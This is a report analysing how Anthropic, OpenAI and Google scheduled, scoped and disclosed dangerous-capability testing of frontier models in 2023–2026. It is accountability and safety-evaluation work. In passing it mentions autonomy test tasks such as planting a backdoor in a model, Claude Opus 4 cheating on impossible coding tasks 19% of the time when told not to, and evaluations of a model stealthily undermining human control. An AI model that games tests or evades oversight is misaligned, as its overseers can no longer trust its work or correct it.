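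A longer report on Opus, published in May 2024, included an informal forecast. Anthropic's teams estimated that with three more months of work on elicitation and no further pretraining, Opus had a 30% chance of reaching the warning score for autonomy, a 30% chance of reaching at least one of the scores for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and a 5% chance of reaching the score for cyberattacks. The chance of reaching at least one of them was therefore between 30% and 65%, depending on how far the three outcomes overlapped. An employee who contributed to the forecast warned against placing much confidence in it, partly because the warning scores were about to change. Reaching a warning score also would not have meant that Opus was dangerous. Still, Anthropic's staff thought that better elicitation alone had a fair chance of changing a test result.

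The safety buffer was meant to give warning before a model reached a dangerous capability. To establish a 6x buffer, testers would plot scores against effective compute for several models and decide which score corresponds to the dangerous capability. They would then find the score expected from a model with one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous score, and set the warning there. In one domain, which it did not name, Anthropic had not designed its tests to do this and relied instead on "empirical observations and rough predictions".

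Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale. Yet the company had observed in its May 2024 *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* that each new generation of models has emergent capabilities, which makes the next generation hard to anticipate. A particular skill can appear suddenly even while average performance improves smoothly, and a buffer has to work for that skill.

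The weak elicitation and the unproven buffer also made each other worse. In March 2024, Anthropic had said that the buffer in its warning scores allowed for imperfect elicitation, but by October it had acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. A test in that domain could therefore have been run on time and still have missed a model approaching a threshold. Anthropic was probably right that its 2024 models posed little catastrophic risk, but that was mainly because the models were still weak.

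### The new autonomy tests

The 2023 policy listed five tasks for testing whether a model could act and replicate on its own:

- set up a copy of Anthropic's service that steals customers' access keys
- write a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines
- fine-tune an open language model so that it contains a backdoor
- break into a deliberately vulnerable service
- add a feature to Flask, a tool for building websites

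Anthropic called these tasks placeholders and predicted that they would "almost certainly change substantially". By June 2024, it was testing whether a model could write code that passed preset checks. Anthropic conceded in its review that the 2023 policy could be read as requiring an amendment before such a change. It argued that the new tests better measured the intended difficulty, work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

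Five tasks make a very coarse test. A model that could pass 60% of all tasks of this kind would still have a 32% chance of passing two or fewer out of five chosen at random, which would put it below the 50% mark. A larger set of coding problems, which a computer can grade, would reduce that error.

However, the new tests covered a narrower set of skills than the original tasks, which also involved stealing credentials and spreading between machines. Anthropic treated software engineering as a precursor to dangerous autonomy, so it would need further tests only if a model did well. The June addendum gives no pass mark for the coding tests. On a similar test of ordinary coding ability, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems, against 38% for Opus, yet it stayed below Anthropic's threshold for autonomy. The autonomy version must therefore have had harder problems or a pass mark well above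 the old 50%.

### Was 50% a threshold or a warning?

A separate dispute was over what would have happened if a model had reached the 50% mark. In the main text of the 2023 policy, Anthropic used a 50% success rate on the autonomy tasks as part of its definition of an ASL-3 model, which needs the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3. In the appendix, it called the same tests "warning sign evaluations" and described 50% as a conservative figure that provided the safety buffer.

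A model that reaches 50% needs the stricter safeguards if that threshold defines ASL-3, but it may turn out not to need them if the threshold is only a warning.

Anthropic called the mark a "warning indicator" in March 2024 and a "yellow line" in the May report on Opus. If a model scored above the yellow line, staff could no longer rule out that it had the dangerous capability itself, which they called the "red line". A critic who compared AI companies' safety commitments accused Anthropic of turning a threshold into an earlier warning without formally amending its policy. The critic accepted that Opus had not reached the mark, and objected to what Anthropic would have done if it had.

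The member of the Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that only the terminology differed. Another commenter checked the 2023 text and largely agreed. On this reading, the text defined ASL-3 by a whole class of precursors to self-replication, those that take an expert two to eight hours, and the five listed tasks were only examples, so Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy. The critic withdrew the accusation in October 2024.

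On the commenter's reading, though, if the five tasks were typical of the class that defined ASL-3, the warning was set at the same difficulty as the threshold, and any buffer would have to come from the lenient one-in-ten scoring. Nobody had shown that this leniency was equivalent to a 6x buffer in effective compute.

On balance, the 2023 text better supports the charge that the threshold was ambiguous than the charge that Anthropic quietly moved it, since the appendix had linked 50% to the buffer from the start. Anthropic never had to choose between the two readings, because Opus failed at least three of the five tasks. The new policy dropped the 50% figure and described the capability in words, such as being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Another critic complained that this left outsiders without a number to hold the company to. That objection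 is fair, although the old number had also proved open to interpretation.

### Six months from when?

Anthropic missed its re-testing deadline by three days and responded by extending the interval between tests by three months. The delay alone hardly justifies the extension, so the case for it depends on Anthropic's argument that short intervals lead to rushed tests with poor elicitation. The elicitation gaps in the same review make that argument more credible.

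Critics focused on the wording of the new policy, under which Anthropic makes its preliminary check "routinely", with no set frequency. If staff checked every three months, a comprehensive assessment might not yet be due at a check just before the six-month mark, and the next check would come almost nine months after the last comprehensive assessment. One critic wanted Anthropic to simply promise a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

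The Alignment Stress-Testing team member was puzzled by this request because they thought the policy already contained that promise. Another commenter disagreed and thought the change was meant to set when tests start. The old rule seemed to require each round to finish within three months of the previous one. That is awkward when nobody knows how long a round will take, and it may explain the three-day overrun. The commenter found the new approach reasonable but pointed out that a round begun at six months would finish after the six-month mark. The first critic agreed that Anthropic surely intended a maximum of six months, and mainly wanted to be able to state clearly what the company had committed to.

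A company can control the start date of testing more easily, but the finish date matters more for safety because managers cannot act on results they do not have. The same critic thought six months was fine for the models of 2024 but would not be once models came closer to dangerous capabilities. The critic argued that a company should then test the final model before release instead of relying on tests from months earlier, but acknowledged that testing before release delays the product and pressures staff to hurry.

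### Which intervals have published tests behind them

The 2023 policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and was in force for almost thirteen months. Three-month deadlines counted from that date fell on 19 December, 19 March, 19 June and 19 September. These dates are approximate because Anthropic may have counted from the end of each round instead.

| Period | Published evidence of tests | What is unclear |
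|---|---|---|
| September to December 2023 | None in the Claude 3 documents or the October review | Whether any tests took place |
| December 2023 to March 2024 | Several rounds on Claude 3 Opus, including earlier versions from training | The exact dates |
| March to June 2024 | Tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release | Whether they counted towards the three-month rule |
| June to September 2024 | Possibly the round that finished 3 days late | The model, the date and the results |
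| September to 15 October 2024 | Possibly tests on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Whether they took place before the policy changed |

The first period is the most puzzling because the October review lists no missed interval for late 2023, yet Anthropic seems not to have run a full round of tests then. It had tested a model similar to Claude 2 before the policy took effect, but in March 2024 it called its work on Claude 3 the "first full test of our evaluation process". Anthropic may have run a smaller set of tests in late 2023, or started counting intervals only after the first full round. It also compared Opus with Claude 2.1 on biology questions, so it must have tested Claude 2.1 at some point, though perhaps only for that comparison.

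The May 2024 report on Opus does not document another round of testing. Anthropic adapted it from a report given to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the model's release. That same month, Anthropic stated that it re-tested its most capable model every three months, which is useful evidence of its normal practice, but it gave no dates or results.

In June, Anthropic said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached 4x the effective compute of Opus and that it was testing the model even though its policy did not formally require it to. It did not mention the three-month rule, which would have required tests around then regardless of the growth in compute, because about three months had passed since the release of Opus. Anthropic may have run a separate round of tests to satisfy that rule. If it did not, its policy required the tests it described as voluntary.

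The round that finished three days late is hard to date or match to a model. If Anthropic counted the interval from the end of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet tests in June, the late round ended in about September. It could have been part of the work on the upgraded Sonnet, released on 22 October, or a separate round on a model already on sale. US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* confirms that the US and UK government AI safety institutes jointly tested the upgraded model before release. This is outside evidence that tests took place, but it does not show when Anthropic ran its own.

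Published tests therefore cover two of the four complete periods. These documents do not prove that Anthropic skipped a round in the other two, and the October review, if complete, implies that it did not.

### How far a self-review can be trusted

Anthropic decided what its review would examine and disclose, and it named no outside reviewer. When critics called for stronger independent audits, an Anthropic employee replied that no third party could yet carry one out. A METR employee partly disagreed, saying that METR had limited staff but that developers' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. The METR employee suggested that reviewers could start with lighter work, such as going through a checklist of good practice or placing an observer inside the company.

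Anthropic later tried something closer to this in a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions (Anthropic, 2025). The report included reviews by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, but it assessed the danger from one model and did not audit whether the company had kept its testing schedule.

It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind has published a comparable list of its own lapses. A company that discloses none can look more compliant than one that reports a three-day delay, so Anthropic's four shortfalls are poor evidence that it followed its policy less closely than its competitors followed theirs.

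## How release documents decided whether re-testing was due

A system card is often the only public record of why a developer tested a model for dangerous capabilities and which version it tested. According to their cards from 2024 and 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI usually tested because they were about to launch a model. Three times, Anthropic stated that its policy did not require a full round of tests, but ran tests anyway.

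The table lists nine releases, and no developer said it was testing any of them because effective compute had grown by a set multiple, because six months had passed, or because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had asked for an assessment.

| Release | Stated reason for testing | What the developer ran | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, March 2024 | Commitments in the 2023 policy | Several rounds of tests | Claude 3 Opus, including versions from training |
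| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Voluntary; growth below 4x | Automated tests and a measure of help to non-experts | Undisclosed |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Voluntary; full protocol not triggered | "Comprehensive" tests, including manual red-teaming | Undisclosed |
| o1, December 2024 | Preparedness Framework | Tests during training and a final sweep before launch | A near-final checkpoint |
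| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Launch of a frontier model | Full set, including human trials | Six snapshots; no human trials on the final one |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | None; no system card | Undisclosed at launch | Undisclosed at launch |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Launch of frontier models | Full set | Several snapshots and the release candidates |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Voluntary; neither condition met | Automated tests only | Undisclosed |
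| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Strong performance "warranted" a full assessment | Full set | Several snapshots and the release candidate |

### Tests that the policy did not require

For Claude 3, Anthropic referred to the risk assessments it had committed to in its policy. Three months later, it judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less than 4x ahead of Claude 3 Opus in effective compute, but tested it voluntarily. Anthropic said it still had a lot to learn about how often to run such tests, and cited its voluntary White House, G7 and Seoul summit commitments to do targeted testing before any major release. It planned to convene its Responsible Scaling Officer, evaluation leads and outside experts if the model exceeded a preset score, to decide whether it needed more intensive testing or stronger protections.

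The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 22 October 2024, a week after version 2.0 of the policy. Anthropic wrote that it had conducted "comprehensive safety evaluations", but that the model did not trigger the "full evaluation protocol". The wording matters because version 2.0 measures growth from the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment. If the October tests counted as one, the upgraded Sonnet became the new baseline. If neither those nor the June tests counted, the baseline was still Claude 3 Opus, which was more than seven months old, so the six-month condition would seem to have applied and a comprehensive assessment would have been due.

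Anthropic did not name the baseline it used, so a reader cannot tell which model it measured the next 4x increase from. It may have counted the June tests, or "full evaluation protocol" may have been left over from the 2023 policy. The tests it described in October look much like a comprehensive assessment, so the ambiguity probably did not make the release less safe.

The October figures also show how much a model can improve without triggering the clause. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, Claude 3 Opus solved 22.2%, the June version of Sonnet 33.4% and the upgraded version 49.0%. These gains probably didn't trigger the clause because version 2.0 leaves post-training gains out of effective compute. Both versions of Sonnet had an April 2024 knowledge cutoff, which suggests that the upgrade came mostly from post-training.

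The upgraded model could also operate a computer by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic separately considered whether this new ability changed the risks and concluded that its existing tests were adequate for the time being. It reasoned, for example, that computer use would add little to the risk from biological weapons unless the model also did well on tests of knowledge and skill.

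### Which version of o1 OpenAI tested

OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 5 December 2024. In the original system card, OpenAI (2024) described the model it had tested for dangerous capabilities as "near-final" and warned that the production model's scores might vary. In capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text, o1 did worse than o1-preview, the version OpenAI had released in September. It solved 13% of the college-level exercises, compared with 25% for o1-preview, and 13% of the professional ones, compared with 16%.

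In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi quoted an OpenAI employee, who said that OpenAI had run the preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well, and that the released model was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". Thezvi objected that OpenAI had published a weaker model's results under a stronger model's name, in a document meant to establish that the stronger model was safe to release. Thezvi asked OpenAI which results described the released model, and had no substantive reply after two days.

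On 19 December, OpenAI (2024) added a section to the card that largely settles the question:

- OpenAI ran the preparedness tests, which cover dangerous capabilities, on the near-final checkpoint. External red-teamers used this version too.
- It ran its ordinary safety tests, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests, on the version released on 5 December.
- It launched an improved o1 on 17 December, which the card does not cover.

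Thezvi was therefore right about the preparedness tests but wrong to assume that the refusal scores also came from an older checkpoint.

OpenAI argued that it did not need to repeat the preparedness tests because the base model was the same and the later changes were "incremental post-training improvements", mainly in following instructions and formats. It did not present this decision as an application of its 2x rule.

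The argument has a weakness. OpenAI had attributed o1's lower hacking scores largely to its poorer instruction-following, and OpenAI's last changes to the model improved instruction-following, so the released o1 would probably have scored higher. Its risk rating might well have stayed the same, since OpenAI had also rated o1-preview as low risk in cybersecurity despite its higher scores. OpenAI did not publish the released version's results on the hacking exercises, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

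Anthropic faced the same problem two months later. It had run human trials on an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and did not repeat them on the final model. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that staff verified that the final model's scores on every automated test fell within the range of the earlier snapshot's, a check that OpenAI's explanation does not mention. Human trials can reveal things that automated tests miss, but this check would probably have detected a large jump in ability.

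### How reasoning models improved without a large new pretraining run

Developers had long made models more capable by pretraining larger ones, which means training them to predict enormous amounts of text. Reasoning models such as o1 owe much of their improvement to a later stage, called reinforcement learning. In a typical version, it works like this:

1. Engineers take a pretrained model, which can already write out its reasoning but makes many mistakes.
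2. They give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming exercises.
3. The model makes many attempts at each problem, writing a long chain of thought each time.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers become more likely.
5. The process repeats over a great many problems.

OpenAI says the o1 models learned through this training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The models also gain capability during use, when they can apply more computation to a hard question by writing a longer chain of thought. Neither gain requires a new pretraining run, though reinforcement learning can also use a lot of compute. OpenAI's description of o1's training includes no compute figures.

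The improvement extended to subjects relevant to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 59% on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, 18 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier flagship model. The o1 models scored 57–60% on 25 reasoning puzzles from quantitative trading firms, a gain of 25–28 points.

A clause tied only to pretraining would miss these gains, but OpenAI's 2023 clause also covered better methods and any "major algorithmic breakthrough". OpenAI did not say in its account of the o1 tests whether it considered reinforcement learning on this scale such a breakthrough.

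Reasoning also makes effective compute harder to define. In October 2024, Anthropic left o1 out of its comparison tables because the model computed at length before responding, which made a fair comparison difficult. Developers face the same difficulty when comparing their own models. A new model might be 3x ahead of its predecessor with a short chain of thought and 6x ahead with a long one, so whether it passes a 4x limit would depend on how long a chain of thought the testers allowed it to use.

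Users could set the length of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking. Anthropic tested snapshots of the model with and without extended thinking where possible, and the benefit varied. On questions about biological weapons, the graders observed that extended thinking often did not seem to improve the answers.

### OpenAI's tests during training

OpenAI's 2x rule was in force when the company trained o1, and the o1 card contains some evidence of repeated testing. OpenAI wrote that it ran evaluations "throughout model training and development" and then a final sweep before launch. External red-teamers also had access to snapshots from various stages of o1's training between October and early December 2024.

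That is reasonable evidence that OpenAI tested o1 more than once before it was finished. It does not establish that OpenAI tested at every doubling of effective compute, because OpenAI gave neither the dates of its own tests nor the growth in effective compute between them. If a finished model has *K* times the effective compute of the last model tested, a developer that tests at every doubling has to run about log₂*K* rounds, so an 8x gain requires three. Readers could have checked whether the total gain and the number of rounds were compatible if OpenAI had published just those two figures.

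In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. Eight people familiar with the process said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, compared with several months in the past. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and one of them said that they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers were to have less than a week with o3, the reasoning model OpenAI was about to release.

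OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The reply is convincing for automated tests, which can run in parallel on many computers, but less so for tests that depend on people. When OpenAI studied how far o1 helped six biology experts with questions about biological threats, the experts used the model over a week. OpenAI also acknowledged that using a model repeatedly over weeks or months might have effects that its evaluations did not capture.

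OpenAI's re-testing clause set when to test, so even a hurried round of tests would have satisfied it if done at the required time.

### Anthropic's launches in 2025

Anthropic's policy in force required a comprehensive assessment only when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, whether or not Anthropic meant to release it. But from February 2025, Anthropic described the policy as though release itself required testing. In the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it wrote that the policy requires comprehensive evaluations "prior to releasing frontier models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 repeats the sentence.

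The two accounts are compatible if "frontier models" means notably more capable models. Anthropic may well have thought that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 obviously qualified, and skipped the formal comparison. The two models were released only three months apart, so the six-month condition cannot explain the tests on Opus 4. Anthropic either judged that Opus 4 had passed the 4x threshold or routinely tested it as a major model, and the reason it gave fits both explanations.

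For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers a very wide range of evaluations, some required by the policy. The reason for testing Claude Opus 4.5 in November was closer to the clause's wording. According to that model's *System Card* (2025), the model's strong performance across many evaluations meant that it "warranted a comprehensive assessment". Anthropic did not convert that performance into a multiple of effective compute. It had also tested snapshots throughout training, so some testing took place before anyone knew how well the finished model would perform.

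Testing at every launch was stricter in practice than the six-month rule, at least in 2025. Anthropic released major models in February, May, August, September and November and ran dangerous-capability tests on all of them, though only automated ones in August. But a launch rule ties testing to the product calendar. If a company stopped releasing models and kept improving one for internal use, the rule would not require tests, while Anthropic's written clause still would.

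Testing several snapshots also gave Anthropic some protection against choosing an unrepresentative version. Anthropic found that some snapshots of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better on weapons-related tests, and others on hacking or autonomy, so it gave its decision-makers the scores from every snapshot. The highest score is the right one for ruling out a danger, because it shows what the training process can produce.

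### Claude Opus 4.1

The clearest application of a re-testing clause came in August 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, an update to May's Opus 4. In its *System Card Addendum* (2025), Anthropic quoted the definition of "notably more capable" and concluded that, compared with Opus 4, the new model had neither 4x the effective compute nor six months' worth of post-training improvements. The company then cited the rule that "no further testing is necessary" for a model below that standard.

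Anthropic nevertheless ran automated tests, which it called voluntary, to track the model's progress and check its own assumptions. It left out the slower and more expensive parts of a comprehensive assessment:

- trials that measure how much the model helps people
- red-teaming by experts
- new pre-release tests by government partners
- one of its two sets of AI research tasks
- a survey of employees who used the model

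Anthropic also gave low priority to tests on which its models already scored near the maximum. Opus 4.1 would have the same ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic had applied to Opus 4 as a precaution, so it mainly tested whether the new model might need the next level, ASL-4.

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Threshold given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges solved | 16 of 35 | 18 of 35 | None |
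| Hard software problems solved, on average | 16.6 of 42 | 18.4 of 42 | 50%, or 21 problems |
| Creative biology | 0.47 | 0.48 | Not stated |
| First long virology task | 0.84 | 0.86 | Not stated |
| Second long virology task | 0.72 | 0.67 | Not stated |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 2.99x | 2.84x | 4x |
| Training a text-based agent | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.9 |
| Writing a compiler, basic tests passed | 64.4% | 74.4% | Not stated |
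| Writing a compiler, advanced tests passed | 9.4% | 6.8% | Not stated |

Overall, the new model was slightly better than Opus 4 at hacking and software, about the same at biology and slightly worse at AI research. It did worse on five of the six AI research tasks and had a mixed result on the sixth, the compiler task. Anthropic concluded that the improvements were incremental and that the lower scores were within normal fluctuations.

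The Cybench result is weak evidence of any change. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. A model that solves a challenge in only 2.3% of attempts therefore has an even chance of getting credit for it. A difference of two challenges out of 35 could easily be luck.

The gain on the harder software problems from SWE-bench Verified is also small, but it closed about two-fifths of the gap to Anthropic's 50% threshold. Opus 4 was 4.4 problems short, and Opus 4.1, a minor update, was 2.6 short. Two more gains of the same size would take a model past the threshold.

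Anthropic also used the addendum to correct some errors in its May results. Two of the five scores for evading the screening of DNA orders had been wrong. Anthropic had also reported that Opus 4 cheated 5% of the time on impossible coding tasks when told not to, and it corrected that figure to 19%.

### Could an outsider check the 4x judgement?

Anthropic released Opus 4.1 about two and a half months after Opus 4, so it could hardly have met the six-month condition unless Anthropic was counting improvements from an earlier model.

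Readers cannot check the 4x condition, because the addendum contains no estimate of effective compute. Anthropic also did not publish the curve it would need for the calculation or explain how it had combined the test results. It wrote that the scores were "consistent with" a model below the limit, but the tests were noisy, and scores from noisy enough tests can be consistent with both 1.5x and 5x. The score for training a text-based agent fell by about a third between two models that Anthropic considered very similar. If chance can produce a fall of that size, it could also hide a real improvement.

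One indirect way to check whether the judgement is plausible is to use the average growth rates from Anthropic's 2024 policy. At those rates, effective compute would grow by a factor of 35^(2.5/12), or about 2.1, over two and a half months. Without post-training gains, the factor would be 11.8^(2.5/12), or about 1.7. Both are well below 4, although a single model can differ greatly from the average.

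The other method is to compare Opus 4.1 with earlier releases that Anthropic also placed below 4x. Between Claude 3 Opus and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of problems solved on an internal coding test rose by 26 percentage points. The rise for Opus 4.1, on a different and harder set of problems, was about 4 points. By the standard Anthropic applied in 2024, Opus 4.1 was well below the limit. This shows only that Anthropic was consistent, because nobody outside the company could check the 2024 judgement either.

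Anthropic was therefore probably right that no comprehensive assessment was due, but readers had to trust its estimate of the multiple that decided the question. It could have published that estimate with a margin of error or let an outside reviewer see the calculation.

More recent comparisons still use words rather than numbers. On its Transparency Hub in 2026, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5.5 as "not more capable than our most advanced models" and less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most of its tests. This claim is easier to assess than a multiple of effective compute because it only requires ranking the models.

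### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not have a separate card.

OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models, and testing a weaker model adds little if the company has tested a more capable one with similar safeguards and found the risk acceptable. This argument is sensible, but it depends on the new model being weaker in the dangerous areas as well as in general, and at launch OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the models in those areas. GPT-4.1 was also much better than GPT-4o in at least one relevant skill. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, against 33.2% for GPT-4o.

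The missing card does not prove that OpenAI skipped any tests. The 2x rule was still in force that day and made no exception for non-frontier models. GPT-4.1 may have been below the limit if OpenAI measured growth from its strongest tested model, but a test could well have been due if it measured from GPT-4o. OpenAI did not say which baseline it used or whether it had applied the clause.

For Opus 4.1, Anthropic at least quoted its rule, named the baseline and published test results that critics could examine. For GPT-4.1, whether re-testing was due depended on whether OpenAI classed the model as "frontier". The day after GPT-4.1's release, OpenAI's new framework made that term more important by including it in the rule on what to test.

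## Safety reports published after release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025. It published no results from dangerous-capability tests on the model until 28 April, 34 days later. In August, sixty British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, of breaking an international safety pledge. OpenAI had also released GPT-4o and its deep research tool weeks or months before publishing their system cards.

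When a safety report came out after the model's release, nobody outside the developer could check on release day whether the developer had followed its re-testing clause. The tests themselves may still have been done on time.

### What Google published, and when

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Event | Information about dangerous-capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases the model as "experimental" | None |
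| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a short model card | A mention of the tests, without results |
| 28 April | 34 | Google expands the card to 17 pages | First results; a mention of unnamed outside testers |
| 9 May | 45 | Google updates the card for a new version | Results in four risk areas; a partial re-test of the new version |
| 17 June | 84 | Google publishes a technical report | Results for later versions; findings of unnamed outside testers |
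| 29 August | 157 | Lawmakers publish their letter | Google names some of the outside testers to the press |

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) mentioned the Frontier Safety Framework in a single bullet point, as one of several kinds of evaluation. It included scores for mathematics, coding and ordinary content safety, but none for dangerous capabilities. Google said a report on those was "coming soon". It published an expanded card twelve days later. According to TIME, Google concluded there that the model showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

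By 9 May, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) had a full section on the framework. It covered four risk areas: CBRN weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and deceptive alignment, defined here as a model's ability to stealthily undermine human control. Google found that the model had not reached any critical capability level (CCL), though it had passed one alert threshold, for help with cyberattacks.

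Google had released an improved version of the model three days earlier, which *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025) described as better at coding. Google repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests on this version. In areas other than cybersecurity, it relied on the March version's results, which were below the alert thresholds.

Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), says that Google originally ran its full set of evaluations because Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown "marked improvements across the board" over Gemini 2.0 Pro. This resembles the framework's rule about exceptional gains, but Google did not say when it noticed the improvement. Neither the technical report nor either version of the card described above gives dates for the dangerous-capability tests.

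### Did the tests come before the release?

Google maintained throughout that it had tested the model before release. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had done "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report would follow. A week later, when Google had still not published a model card, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported the statement in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

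Assurance evaluations are checks by staff outside the team that develops the model. It is unclear whether the spokesperson meant to include the framework's dangerous-capability tests. Google listed the two kinds of test separately in the April card but under the same heading in the June report.

The April card is more explicit. Google wrote that its evaluations "were held prior to release" and listed framework tests among them. However, the card covers the "Preview" version of the model. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, lists that version as available on 16 April and describes it as essentially the same as the experimental one. "Release" could therefore mean the release of either version. Google had removed the phrase by 9 May, although that may have been routine editing.

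Google's framework may not have required tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, because version 2.0 called for regular tests but did not tie them to launches. Google relied on its alert thresholds to cover the time between rounds of testing. In the May model card, it wrote that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical capability level (CCL). Google could have released the new model based on the old results and completed the new tests afterwards without clearly breaching its framework.

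Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested that the April card might be thin either because Google had still not finished its safety tests or because it had adopted a policy of withholding results until the model was available to all users. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) also reported that Google planned a fuller safety report only "once per model family".

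The second explanation fits better with what Google had already said. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because it was an "experimental" release, and that Google would publish one at the production launch, covering tests it had already done. Google did not keep strictly to this policy, since it published results in April while the model was still a preview. Bankston's first explanation remains possible, at least for some of the tests.

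The "experimental" label is a weak reason for withholding a safety report. Doshi described experimental releases as limited and meant for collecting feedback, but days earlier Google had offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions according to TIME. Someone seeking help with a cyberattack could use the model regardless of its label. The label might have justified publishing a provisional report with a warning that the model would change.

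### The charge of broken promises

Critics relied mainly on two sets of voluntary commitments. On 17 April, a Google spokesperson called the suggestion that the company had broken any of them "inaccurate". Whether the spokesperson was right depends on which commitment is considered.

The White House commitments of July 2023 covered models more powerful than any then on the market. Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* reproduces the commitments' examples of existing models, which include GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, so Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly in scope. The companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", as worded by SSTI, a US non-profit that follows science and technology policy. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities where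 it was responsible to disclose them.

The April card fell short of that description because it had no dangerous-capability results. The expanded card, published twelve days later, largely made up for this. The promise had no deadline, so Google can reasonably claim to have kept it. But a reader would expect a report to come out at about the same time as the release, and without a deadline a company could delay one indefinitely while insisting that it was coming. Nolan and Kahn also cited a similar promise of public reporting in the G7 code of conduct of October 2023. The wording they quoted sets no deadline either.

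In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, the companies agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google said that it had assessed the risks before deployment, and PauseAI accused it of violating only the "spirit" of the commitment to do so.

PauseAI had a stronger case on the eighth commitment. As reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, it requires companies to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risks. In April, Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model. Google mentioned third-party testers in the expanded card and described their methods and findings by subject in June, but still did not name them or say whether any government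 was involved.

The eighth commitment has no deadline and does not require companies to name their testers, so the June report partly met it. But Google had promised to explain the role of governments, if any, and did not do so for about five months, which makes this the best-supported of the charges.

### The UK institute and the lawmakers' letter

Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced AI. In August, Google told TIME that it had also shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI, but only after the model's release on 25 March. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other testers.

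AISI got access too late for its findings to affect the decision to release the model in March, or for it to confirm that Google had run its own tests before then. By contrast, the British and American institutes had both tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The late access is not a clear breach of the Seoul commitments, which allow a company to consult outsiders "as appropriate", but it removed the most obvious independent check on Google's account.

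A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that Gemini 2.5, like the company's other models, underwent safety checks "as part of our development process", including checks by AISI. This is consistent with the late access only if the development process includes the period after the model became available to hundreds of millions of people. Google kept changing the model until June.

Other outside testing also seems to have come late. The groups described in the June report had several weeks of access to the version Google released on 6 May, 42 days after the first public release, but did not test the final version. Some outside testers may have seen an earlier version, because Google had already mentioned third parties in April.

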